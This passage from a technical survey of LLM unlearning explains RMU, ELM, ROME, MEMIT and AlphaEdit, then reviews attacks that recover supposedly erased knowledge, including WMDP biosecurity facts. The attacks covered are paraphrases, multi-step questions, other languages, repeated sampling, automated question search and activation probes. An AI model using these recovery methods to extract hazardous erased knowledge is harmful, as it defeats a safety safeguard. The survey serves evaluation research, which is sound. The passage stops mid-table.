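Suppose the original model continues "Harry Potter's best friend is" with "Ron" at a probability of 0.6 and "someone" at 0.1. If the expert version gives "Ron" 0.8 and the novice version gives it 0.2, its weight becomes 0.6 × (0.2 / 0.8) = 0.15 when $\eta$ is 1. If the expert gives "someone" 0.05 and the novice gives it 0.2, its weight becomes 0.1 × (0.2 / 0.05) = 0.4, more than the weight for "Ron". Gandikota and colleagues set $\eta$ to 500, so the ratio of novice to expert probability almost entirely determines the weights. A second loss keeps the model's predictions on other texts close to the original ones. Smaller models need a third loss, which trains them to write fluently when asked about the erased subject.

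In Zephyr, ELM changes only layers 4 to 7, and it does so through low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, giving $W+BA$. With a rank of 4, the usual setting for ELM, this addition can respond to only four directions in the input. The restriction protects other knowledge. Training without it lowered the biosecurity score a little further, to 25.4%, but also cut accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, to 45.2%. With the adapters, MMLU accuracy stayed near its original level:

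| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% | 24.8 |
| ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% | 10.9 |

Reverse perplexity uses a second language model to measure how improbable the edited model's text about the erased subject is. ELM's lower figure means that its text is more fluent than RMU's, although it often goes off topic.

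ELM reduced Llama-2-7B-chat's accuracy on four-option Harry Potter questions from 66.4% to 38.3%. RMU reduced it only to 51.0%, though Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that a more thorough search for settings might have improved RMU's result.

On forbidden texts, both RMU and ELM produced unusually long or short activation vectors in the early layers. This disturbance continued to the last layer in the RMU model but disappeared by the middle layers in the ELM model. Probes trained to pick out the right answer from the activations scored near chance at every layer in both models. The knowledge may have been removed, or the edited layers may no longer pass on the input that later layers need to retrieve it. In the second case, later layers may still hold facts that a probe cannot detect because they never appear in the activations. Restoring the original activations tests those later layers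 more directly.

Gandikota and colleagues also retrained the ELM model on the forget set. Biosecurity accuracy rose from 29.7% to 42.2%, reversing about a third of the drop ELM had caused, and cybersecurity accuracy rose from 27.2% to 29.4%. There was no reference model for comparison, so some of this gain may be new learning rather than recovered knowledge.

### ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit: calculated changes

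Other methods use a formula to calculate the change to the weights. They locate MLP layers that matter for recalling facts, then rewrite those layers' output matrices. Researchers developed these methods to correct or replace facts, but they can also be used for unlearning if the new answer is meaningless.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), the earliest of the three. One example edit changes the model's location for the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. ROME treats the output matrix $W$ of one middle MLP layer as a memory that maps keys to values. A key here is the whole list of coefficients that the layer computes for an input, whereas the neuron-by-neuron reading gives each neuron its own key.

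The editor first runs short texts ending in "Space Needle" through the model and records the coefficients at the last token of the name. Their average over 50 random beginnings is the key $k_*$. Next comes a search for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". The search includes a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that it still treats the Space Needle as the same sort of thing. The final step is a single change to the matrix:

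$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records how keys vary in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, because the denominator cancels. For any other key $k$, the layer's output shifts by

$$\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_*-Wk_*)$$

This shift is small when $k$ has little in common with $k_*$, which is how ROME limits damage to other facts. The edit replaces the layer's old output for the Space Needle, at least for the averaged key. It does not change the weights of other layers that may supply the same fact.

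Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, puts all the new keys in a matrix $K_1$ and the gaps between desired and current outputs in a matrix $R$. The change to one layer is

$$\Delta=RK_1^{\top}(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ stands for the keys of existing knowledge and restrains the change. MEMIT spreads the work over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It calculates what the stream should look like after the last of these, then goes through them in order, so that layer 3 supplies a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time with MEMIT but only 21.0% of the time with ROME, which had to make the edits one after another.

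AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, adds a stricter guard for the knowledge that should stay. Let $K_0$ contain the keys of 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia. AlphaEdit multiplies the change by a projection matrix $P$ that deletes any response to those keys, so that $(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0$. For a first batch of edits, the projected change is

$$\Delta P=RK_1^{\top}P\,(K_1K_1^{\top}P+I)^{-1}$$

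In practice, AlphaEdit's protection is approximate, because few directions are completely unused and the method treats nearly unused ones as free. After 2,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's changes succeeded in 98.9% of CounterFact cases and MEMIT's in 65.7%.

### A strong signal over an old fact

All three methods use a key taken from the subject's name. This kind of transformer processes text from left to right, so the residual stream at "Space Needle" cannot depend on a question that follows the name. The edited layer therefore writes the same new vector whether the question is about the city or the architect.

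Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, asked MEMIT-edited models for a different fact about the edited subject. The inserted answer was more probable than the correct one in 70 to 75% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 2% for unedited Llama-3.1-8B. For questions about the same relation but a different subject, the rate was 18 to 21%. In an unlearning test, a model might therefore appear to have forgotten everything about a person when one strong signal is masking the rest.

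Some of that strength is an unintended effect of the search for the new vector. Ye and colleagues found that the usual search takes very large steps, which produce vectors of abnormal length. Smaller steps brought the lengths back into the normal range and reduced the unwanted answers.

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether the original facts remain in the model after an edit. They searched for a single mask, a set of positions in the edited matrix to set to zero, that would bring back the old answers across 3,000 different edits. They then applied it to 1,700 others. Zeroing between 4.5 and 15.3% of a matrix made the old answer more probable than the new one for 68 to 82% of these unseen edits, across three models and both ROME and MEMIT. Without the mask, this was true of at most 7%.

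Checking which of two answers the model prefers is a lenient test, since the mask could pass it just by weakening the new answer. However, the masked model's top prediction also matched the original model's in 60 to 78% of cases. The test facts used the same ten relations as the training facts, so the mask could reflect which answers are common. But it could hardly supply the right answer for each unseen subject, so most of the old facts must still have been in the weights.

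Holmov and colleagues trace the suppression to attention. The edited layer writes an amplified signal, and later layers attend to it so strongly that the original fact is no longer passed on. When the researchers applied the mask during editing, the edits' success rate fell from 98% to 38%, which suggests that the edits depend on this mechanism.

*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a different approach that also covers AlphaEdit. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a size, and earlier work had found that edits sit mostly in the largest ones. Jiang and colleagues weakened parts of those patterns. This moved selected facts back towards the original model's behaviour, without access to that model, and left many other edits in place. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, the repaired model matched the edited one on 74%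 of the facts meant to stay edited, compared with 21% when the largest patterns were deleted whole.

### Vectors that fine-tuning leaves alone

Methods that directly rewrite an MLP output matrix necessarily change value vectors. Fine-tuning can usually alter every weight, including those in the value vectors, but it seems to work mainly by changing the coefficients.

*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* used Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, and had each model unlearn ten well-known concepts. One method was gradient difference. The other was DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains the model to prefer a substitute answer to the original one. The researchers then restored one kind of component from the original model, five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how much of the old behaviour returned:

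$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{\text{error after restoring}}{\text{error before restoring}}$$

The error is the mean squared difference from the original model's logits over the next 30 tokens, on ten questions per concept. A score of 1 means complete recovery.

| Restored from the original model | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| Value vectors, in any layers | below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, in middle or late layers | above 0.3 |
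| MLP coefficients, in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | above 0.9 at best |

The first row shows that changes to the value vectors don't cause the unlearning effect. The high scores further down are weaker evidence that the knowledge survived. By the last layers, the original model has already retrieved the answer, so its coefficients there can contain the answer. A retrained reference model given the same coefficients might also improve, but the experiment didn't include this control.

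Hong, Yu and colleagues introduced ConceptVectors, a benchmark that looks at the weights themselves (*Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, 2024; final version published as *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, 2025). They searched the same two models for single value vectors that represent a recognisable concept. GPT-4 rated how clearly each candidate's 200 most favoured tokens pointed to one concept, and the researchers checked the highest-rated vectors by hand. A vector in layer 20 of Llama favoured "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand".

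To confirm that a vector mattered, they added random noise to it. They kept the vector only if the model's answers about its concept changed substantially while answers about five other concepts stayed similar. This left 285 vectors, 105 in layers 12 to 27 of Llama and 180 in layers 8 to 28 of OLMo.

After unlearning, Hong and colleagues compared each vector's favoured tokens with the original list. An overlap of 1 means that the two lists are identical. They also scored the model's answers by their shared wording with its answers before unlearning, using a measure called BLEU. These are some of the results for Llama:

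| Method | Overlap of favoured tokens | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| NPO with a retain term, MLP output matrices only | 0.983 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| MEMIT, with a meaningless new answer | 0.725 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Needle | 0.022 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Fine-tuning left the concept vectors almost untouched, even when it was restricted to the matrices that contain them. MEMIT altered them more. Needle, a comparison method, uses the vector's location, which the benchmark supplies. It damages that vector with noise and then applies gradient ascent to it alone. This changes less than 0.001% of the model's weights, yet the score for answers about the concept fell to 0.46. Damaging a randomly chosen concept vector instead left that score close to 1, so the effect depends on which vector is damaged. The surviving answers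 indicate that other weights also hold some of the knowledge.

Needle was less precise than this comparison suggests, because the score for answers about other concepts fell to 0.53. The gradient ascent step may be responsible. The test for selecting vectors used only noise, and it accepted a vector only if damaging it this way spared other concepts.

Hong and colleagues also measured how strongly the model used the intact vectors. Over ten concepts in Llama, the average coefficient was 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after DPO. Two adversarial prompts raised it to about 3.1 after gradient difference and 2.1 after DPO. The prompts also raised the coefficient in the original model, so their effect isn't specific to unlearned models, but they can still make a suppressed vector active enough to affect the answer. When the researchers tuned Needle to keep the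 score on other concepts between 0.7 and 0.8, adversarial prompts recovered almost nothing about the target concept in Llama, with a score of at most 0.05. For fine-tuning methods at the same level of retained knowledge, the score was more than 0.4 higher.

ConceptVectors covers only concepts with a clear vector of their own, so Needle's success may not extend to knowledge that is more spread out. Hong and colleagues didn't test RMU or ELM, but those methods usually edit layers somewhere between 3 and 7, and every vector in the benchmark is in layer 8 or later. In models organised like the benchmark's two, RMU and ELM would leave these vectors unchanged. They would also leave the token embeddings, the starting vectors for each token, unchanged. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) identifies these embeddings as a source of knowledge that MLP-focused erasure overlooks.

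### How much of each edit is removal

These experiments support a different judgement for each method:

| Edit | Suppression | Possible removal |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | The junk vector, which hides much of the lost knowledge | Old contributions of MLP neurons in the three edited layers |
| ELM | Any facts in later layers that the edited layers no longer help retrieve | Early lookup in layers 4 to 7 |
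| ROME and MEMIT | An amplified signal that hides most of the original facts | The edited layers' old output for the subject's key |
| Gradient difference and DPO | Lower coefficients and altered attention | Little in the value vectors; other weights remain largely untested |
| Needle | None by design | The content of one value vector |

AlphaEdit probably belongs with ROME and MEMIT, because it makes the same kind of change and Jiang and colleagues could reverse it too. ELM is the hardest to classify, because its probe results fit either column.

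The evidence on RMU, ELM and the value vectors is mostly from 2024 and comes from fairly gentle interventions. Researchers have since tested such models with heavier retraining and by restoring whole layers of activations, which can recover knowledge that the earlier experiments would have missed.

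## Does the knowledge return when the question is changed or repeated?

A chatbot user can reword a question, approach it through a related fact, switch languages or ask it a hundred times. Any of these may recover the knowledge through a pathway that the edit did not change. They also give a model that lacks the knowledge more chances to guess correctly.

### New wordings and new formats

Fine-tuning methods usually train on only one or a few wordings of the fact to be removed, and the loss falls once the model stops answering those. A new wording produces different coefficients in the MLP layers and different attention at the last position. If the edit works by lowering coefficients or adding an opposing signal, these differences may be enough for the model to give the answer again.

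*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) tested RMU and an older method, LLMU, and found that simple changes to the prompt raised accuracy on unlearning benchmarks by up to 1750%. An increase that large means the score rose to 18.5 times its starting value, so the starting accuracy was at most about 5.4%. Guessing on a four-option test would give 25%, so a model that scores 5% is either avoiding the right answer or failing to reply in the expected form. Some of the gain could come from fixing that rather than from recovered knowledge.

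*Learning What to Forget* (2026) scores each question by the worst result over several paraphrases, because one successful paraphrase is enough to expose a fact. The protocol it builds on used the average. It also tests each paraphrase after a few solved questions from the retain set, which may lead a model that has learned to refuse to answer again. According to the paper, a low score certifies that no paraphrase recovered the content, but this is true only of the paraphrases it tested.

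A multiple-choice question changes the task more than a paraphrase does, because the prompt includes the right answer. A model that can't produce "historical fiction" when given Carmen Montenegro's name may still choose the phrase when it appears as an option, perhaps by retrieving the association from the phrase to the name.

*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested the effect of question format on LLaVA, a model that reads images and text, using school science questions. Under ordinary fine-tuning, LLaVA mostly memorised particular question layouts, so the researchers shuffled the options during training to make it learn the content. After unlearning, they took the forget questions that the model now got wrong in the original order and asked them again with the options rotated and reversed. The unlearned models answered 25% of these correctly in every new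 order, compared with 6% for the retrained reference model. At the two larger learning rates, the figure ranged from 7 to 38% and was above the reference model's for every method. A model is unlikely to be right in every order by luck, and the reference model's score indicates how often that happens, so this is good evidence that unlearning had suppressed the answers only in their original format.

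### Questions that pass through the forgotten fact

Answering a multi-step (or "multi-hop") question requires using one fact to find another. *Breaking Chains* (2024) gives the example "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?", which requires knowing who runs Tesla and where he was born. If a model has really lost the first fact, it should no longer be able to answer, although the paper acknowledges that people may disagree about how much of a chain of facts should be removed.

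Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Unlearning Mirage* that multi-step questions and aliases, which are alternative names for the same person or thing, can recover facts that a model seems to have forgotten. According to a summary of the work, *Beyond the Unlearning Mirage*, this happens because direct questions usually use dominant pathways, which unlearning disrupts, while multi-step questions use others that often remain intact.

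This fits the two stages of recall. When a question chains facts together, the model needs the middle fact only in its residual stream, not in its output, but most unlearning losses penalise only the output. An alias consists of different tokens, so the lookup starts from different vectors. An edit like ROME's, which responds to a key calculated from one name, may barely respond to another.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, built six kinds of multi-step question from Wikidata facts and the Harry Potter books. One chain runs from Louis Joseph to France, his country of citizenship, and from France to Europe. The question asks on which continent he held citizenship and doesn't mention France. For each kind of question, they calculated

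$$\text{forget quality}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

which is a different measure from TOFU's score of the same name. The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, as percentages of the original accuracy lost. The task vector method subtracts from the model the weight change that fine-tuning on the forget data would cause. "Backward" questions start from a consequence that is false and ask what must therefore be false too.

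| Method | Direct | Chain | Alias | Elimination | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 69.1 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 59.9 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 39.8 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 10.6 |

A tester who asked the NPO model only direct questions would badly overestimate how much it had forgotten. But in the table, indirect questions don't always recover more knowledge than direct ones. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy more on chain questions than on direct ones, and RMU eliminated most of the accuracy on alias and elimination questions while leaving it largely unchanged on direct ones. Multi-step questions also require reasoning, which unlearning can damage, so a large drop in accuracy on them may have little to do with whether the model still knows the fact.

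Qian and colleagues then repeatedly sampled answers to the questions that each unlearned model had stopped answering. For NPO on Llama, this recovered answers to 49.2% of the direct questions and 59.1% of the multi-step ones. The rate was higher for multi-step questions in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and method. A technique that just repeats the question's key words recovered 30.9% and 34.0% from the same NPO model. These comparisons don't include a model retrained without the data, and there are only a few continents to choose from. A model that had never heard of Louis Joseph might well guess Europe from his name, and repeated sampling would make it more likely to give that answer at least once.

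A model can also answer a multi-step question with no leftover trace of the erased fact, by inferring it from related facts. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that this can happen even when the model holds the related facts with low confidence. If a model has lost Montenegro's genre but retains the fact that she won a prize for historical novels, it can infer the genre, and so could a reference model trained on the prize but never on the genre. For someone who wants the information gone, this leak is as bad as one from a surviving trace. It is much weaker evidence about the edit, though, because the fix is to widen the forget set rather than search for a surviving pathway.

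### Other languages

Chen and colleagues' experiments on knowledge neurons suggested that a model reaches the same fact by a partly different route when the question is in another language. To test how this affects unlearning, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, 2026) translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught a model about the invented authors in one language, made it unlearn two of the 200 in the same or another language, and then asked about those two in all five. Their main unlearning method was DPO with a refusal as the preferred answer. A separate language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the true one.

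These are results for Qwen2.5-7B when the final question was in the language that the model had learned the facts in:

| Facts taught in | Score before | Unlearned in the same language | Unlearned in English | Unlearned in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −90 | −17 |
| German | 90 | −86 | −41 | −86 |
| Turkish | 99 | −95 | −55 | −29 |
| Russian | 95 | −90 | −10 | −11 |
| Chinese | 82 | −77 | 0 | +2 |

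A developer who applied and tested unlearning only in English would not have known that the Chinese answers were unaffected. Forgetting transferred best between languages that share both a script and a family, such as English and German.

In the Turkish row, the model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored only 11 when asked in English, yet unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. Xiang and colleagues think that an English question does reach the stored fact, but the model then fails to put the answer into English. To support this, they told models to reply in the language they had learned the facts in. Before any unlearning, this raised the score of a model taught in English and questioned in German by 61 points. Language pairs with larger gains also tended to show more transfer of forgetting (a correlation of 0.50). A poor score in one language is therefore weak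 evidence that the fact can't be reached from that language, so a tester should also let the model reply in the language it learned the fact in.

Xiang and colleagues compared the residual stream at the end of each question before and after unlearning. It stayed much the same in the early and middle layers and differed mainly in the later ones. They note that similar vectors don't prove that the model is still retrieving the fact, and another of their analyses separated the original and unlearned models by layer 10 on Chinese questions. A test on the activations strengthens the case for suppression. They estimated the typical shift that unlearning causes from English questions about other authors, so the shift couldn't have contained facts about the forgotten authors. Subtracting it while the model ran recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma2-9B. These percentages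 are upper limits because the researchers tuned the strength of the subtraction on the forgotten questions.

Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, controlled the location directly. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on high-school chemistry, history and law questions in seven languages. Then they unlearned the chemistry in English, Spanish and Portuguese, using a version of RMU that updates a single layer, and tested the other four languages as well. The first two columns of results are averages over all seven:

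| Edited layer (of 32) | Chemistry | History and law | History and law in German |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 59.1% | 58% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 21.9% | 1% |
| 9 | 1.3% | 54.7% | 49% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 57.3% | 56% |
| 30 | 74.0% | 59.1% | 58% |

Li and colleagues identified layers 8 to 23 in advance as the region where the same question in different languages produces similar activations. They argue that an edit there changes a representation that all the languages share. For comparison, they ran gradient ascent on every layer with questions in one language. Training on English questions cut English chemistry accuracy from 86% to 28% but left accuracy in the other languages at 43 to 55%. Training on Hindi questions cut Hindi accuracy from 64% to 2% and had no effect on accuracy in any other language.

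The edit at layer 30 failed in every language, including English, a training language, where chemistry accuracy stayed at 86%. The result is therefore not evidence that knowledge forgotten in the training languages survived in others. The damage from very early edits depends on the method. SimNPO at layer 2 cut chemistry accuracy to 0.7%, while accuracy on history and law was still 55.3%. Middle layers did best overall, but the rule for choosing among them needs improvement. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it chose layer 19, where chemistry accuracy was still 15.8%. An edit at layer 12, outside the selected region, brought it down to 1.6% with little extra damage.

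The near-zero scores also don't show that the chemistry knowledge is gone. The same Llama model averaged about 6% before any chemistry fine-tuning, so a model that had only lost what fine-tuning taught it should score about the same. Li and colleagues also measured the probability of the right answer in the middle of the network. For English, it was 1.5% after the layer 9 edit, compared with 23% in the model before fine-tuning. They interpret the drop as evidence that the knowledge was removed. However, RMU pushes the model's activations toward a random target, which would make the answer unreadable whether or not the weights still held it.

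Xiang and colleagues saw most of the change in the late layers, while Li and colleagues found that editing those layers achieved almost nothing. These findings are compatible because a change in a late layer's activations needn't come from that layer's weights, since small changes earlier in the network can add up. Both results fit a model that looks facts up in a form its languages largely share and turns them into words near the end. Ordinary unlearning would then interfere mostly with the second step, in some languages more than others. A middle-layer edit would block the first step, which every language needs, so it would at least suppress the knowledge more broadly.

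### Asking the same question again

Benchmarks usually test a model with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and so gives the same answer each time, but chatbots usually sample tokens at random according to their probabilities. The main barrier to a leak is the first revealing token, because once the model happens to sample it, the rest of the answer tends to follow with high confidence.

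Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this risk with the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ answers:

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1,\dots,S_k)\right]$$

Each $S$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how much one sampled answer reveals. Any scoring method can produce it, such as wording overlap or a judge model's verdict.

The obvious way to estimate leak@k is to draw $k$ answers and take the highest score. That is right on average but very noisy. Reisizadeh and colleagues draw a larger number $n$ and average the highest score over every possible group of $k$ among them. If the scores are simply leak or no leak, and $c$ of the $n$ answers leak, the estimate is the share of groups that contain at least one leak:

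$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If one of ten sampled answers leaks the knowledge and $k$ is 5, there are 252 ways to choose five answers, and 126 of them leave out the leaking one. The estimated chance that at least one of five answers leaks is therefore 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. Treating the observed leak rate of 0.1 as the true rate instead gives $1-0.9^5$, or about 0.41. On average, this simpler method underestimates the risk.

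For graded scores, sort them from lowest to highest as $s_{(1)},\dots,s_{(n)}$ and set $s_{(0)}=0$. The estimate becomes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_{(j)}-s_{(j-1)}\right)\left(1-\binom{j-1}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right)$$

With scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and $k=2$, this gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 0.77. Averaging the highest scores from the three possible pairs, which are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, gives the same result.

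Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 answers per question. On TOFU, they trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to forget 20 authors and counted an answer as a leak if it implied the true answer. The table shows leak@k when sampling from the model's full distribution. The last column is the average score on authors the model should remember. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that balances forgetting and retaining differently.

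| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 | Retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

The second row matters most because the reference model, which has nothing to leak, still produced a correct answer to 62% of the questions (0.622) with 128 tries. Only the part of NPO's 0.745 above that baseline suggests leftover knowledge. BLUR-NPO scored below the baseline.

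Individual answers can mislead in the same way. One question about a BBC news article asks for the new number of bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. Several unlearned models produced the correct answer, 669, within 64 samples, but so did the reference model. A number close to 666 is easy to guess. The evidence of leftover knowledge is stronger for the invented author Ji-Yeon Park, who writes about leadership. The NPO model's single answer was geology, but the most revealing of its 128 answers named leadership. The reference model's most revealing answer was psychology.

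Reisizadeh and colleagues used wording overlap to score leakage on the BBC news part of MUSE. When they drew 128 samples instead of one, leakage rose from 0.23 to 0.94 under NPO and from 0.29 to 0.95 under SimNPO. The original model reached 0.97.

They also used the four-option biosecurity questions from WMDP. Repeated sampling is a poor test on these, because a model that picked at random would include the right letter in ten tries 94% of the time. They therefore had a judge model rate free-form answers, and by that measure too the RMU model leaked more as $k$ grew. The NPO model stayed at 26% on the multiple-choice version however often they sampled. But when they added a fifth option, an apology for not knowing, the NPO model chose it more than 90% of the time, and its free-form answers were gibberish, so its flat score reflects damage to the model as much as forgetting.

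Leakage depends heavily on how the provider samples tokens. On TOFU, leakage hardly grew with $k$ when the researchers restricted sampling to the most probable tokens, even at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. A provider can enforce such a limit only if it keeps the weights private.

### Unlearning the leaks themselves

Reisizadeh and colleagues observe that most unlearning methods train on a fixed forget set, which leaves out other ways the model might reveal the same fact. Their remedy, RULE, begins with a round of ordinary unlearning. It then samples many answers from the current model, adds those that leak the knowledge to the forget set, and unlearns again. It repeats this cycle several times, also adding good answers about retained material to the retain set.

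Leakage on TOFU fell to 0.041 at 128 samples with gradient difference as the underlying method, and the score on retained authors was slightly above the original model's. Results were worse on MUSE, where leakage for RULE with NPO was still 0.68 at 128 samples and the score on retained articles fell from 0.32 to 0.20.

RULE's low score on TOFU shows impressive suppression, but it goes further than unlearning should, because the reference model retrained without the forgotten data scored 0.622 on the same test. A model that almost never gives answers that an ignorant model often guesses must be suppressing them, and MUSE's privacy check is designed to detect this kind of over-suppression. RULE also trains on the test questions, so its low score doesn't show what would happen with other kinds of questions.

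### Searching for a question that works

Instead of fixing the questions in advance, a tester can let a program look for one that succeeds. Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *REBEL*, used a second language model to keep rewriting each question, guided by how much the previous answers had revealed. They tested models with one billion parameters that had unlearned 20 TOFU authors, and counted the share of the 400 questions for which the answer leaked:

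| Method | Ordinary question | 1,000 samples, no refinement | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training with DPO | 0% | 4.75% | 22% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 1.75% | 8.25% |
| RMU | 0.25% | 1.75% | 16.5% |
| NPO | 4.75% | 18.75% | 36.25% |
| SimNPO | 2% | 45.25% | 60% |

SimNPO leaked the most here, although it had near-perfect forget quality in Fan and colleagues' TOFU experiments on a larger model. Rybak and colleagues found that standard forgetting scores poorly predict how much knowledge a search will recover.

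Unlike a real user, the search has access to the right answer and can steer towards it. Some rewritten questions may therefore hint at the answer, and Rybak and colleagues didn't report running the same search on a retrained reference model to check how often that happens. The problem is worse on multiple-choice questions, where the search can use the probability of each option to keep rewrites that favour the right one. On 100 WMDP questions, it raised the score of a model trained to say "I don't know" from 32% to 93%. Steering may not explain all of that increase, since the same search reached only 33% on the SimNPO model and 31% on the gradient difference model, though those two could also be too damaged to steer. Running the search on a reference model would help separate these explanations, and would take little compute on TOFU.

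The refusal-trained model in the top row of the table leaked nothing on the ordinary questions, so a tester who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone. Repeating a question can also miss knowledge that remains. If a question has a 1.5% chance of drawing out the answer each time, about one in twenty runs of 200 samples will never produce it. Taking more samples can reveal lower leak rates for that question, but it doesn't show whether an untested question would draw out the answer.

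## What do the model's internal activations still contain?

When a model gives a wrong answer, its intermediate vectors may still contain the right one. A tester with the weights can run an ordinary question and examine those vectors layer by layer. The logit lens and probes show whether a fact can be read from them. Activation patching is a stronger test because it inserts the vectors into a running model and measures whether they still help produce the answer.

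### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

The logit lens takes the residual stream at a middle layer and multiplies it by the matrix the model normally applies after its final layer. If $h$ is the stream at one position and $W_U$ is that matrix, the lens gives each token $t$ the probability

$$P(t\mid h)=\text{softmax}(W_U h)_t$$

Geva and colleagues used the same conversion to find "quarterback" and "NFL" in the residual stream at the position of Joe Montana's name. The conversion involves no training, so it can't restore a fact the model had lost.

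Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) gave early evidence in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* that deleted facts stay readable in the middle layers. They used ROME and similar methods to delete single facts from models such as GPT-J, then used the logit lens to collect a short list of candidate answers. With 20 candidates, the list included the true answer 38% of the time, even when the edit had reduced that answer's output probability to zero. They allowed a list because an attacker may be able to try every candidate, as with a password, and because people who ask a company to delete their address would hardly be satisfied if it still appeared on a list of 20.

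A list of 20 can also contain the right answer by chance. If the deleted fact is someone's home country, a model that never knew it might well list the right one, and the 38% includes any such lucky guesses. When Patil and colleagues extended the editing objective to the middle layers as well as the output, the attack's success rate fell to 2.4%. This defence was less effective against attacks it wasn't designed for.

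The logit lens can also miss knowledge, because it reads the middle layers as if they arranged information in the same way as the last one. Unlearning may change that arrangement without removing the knowledge. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a corrected version called the Jacobian lens. It estimates, from ordinary text, how a small change in the stream at a middle layer changes the stream at a later layer. The average of these estimates is a matrix $J$, and the lens ranks tokens by $W_U\,\text{Norm}(Jh)$, where Norm is the model's usual rescaling.

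Song and colleagues applied this lens to 398 public models that had unlearned 20 TOFU authors by one of eight methods. They asked questions that pointed to a forgotten author without giving the name. When the model's answer didn't give the name, they checked whether part of it was among the ten highest-ranked tokens anywhere in a band of middle and late layers. They scaled the result so that the retrained reference model scored 0 and the original model scored 1.

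In 85% of the unlearned models, the name was accessible more often than in the reference model. The median score was 0.69 overall, but it was 0.00 for NPO, 0.62 for SimNPO, 0.88 for RMU and 1.00 for fine-tuning on "I don't know" answers. The signal disappeared when the researchers tested invented authors that the models had never seen, so the lens wasn't simply producing names. The pool included models that had failed the ordinary forgetting tests, so the median is a poor guide to what a developer would get by choosing the best run.

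### Training a probe to find the answer

A probe is a small model that learns to predict something from another model's activations, and it can detect arrangements of information that a fixed lens would miss. Gandikota and colleagues' probes scored near chance on both RMU and ELM, but the result depends on what the probe predicts. *Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) tested two kinds of probe on Zephyr-7B and three unlearned versions of it, using the biosecurity questions from WMDP. One kind predicted the letter of the right answer, and the other predicted whether each option was correct.

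| Model | Its own accuracy | Probe for the letter | Probe for each option |
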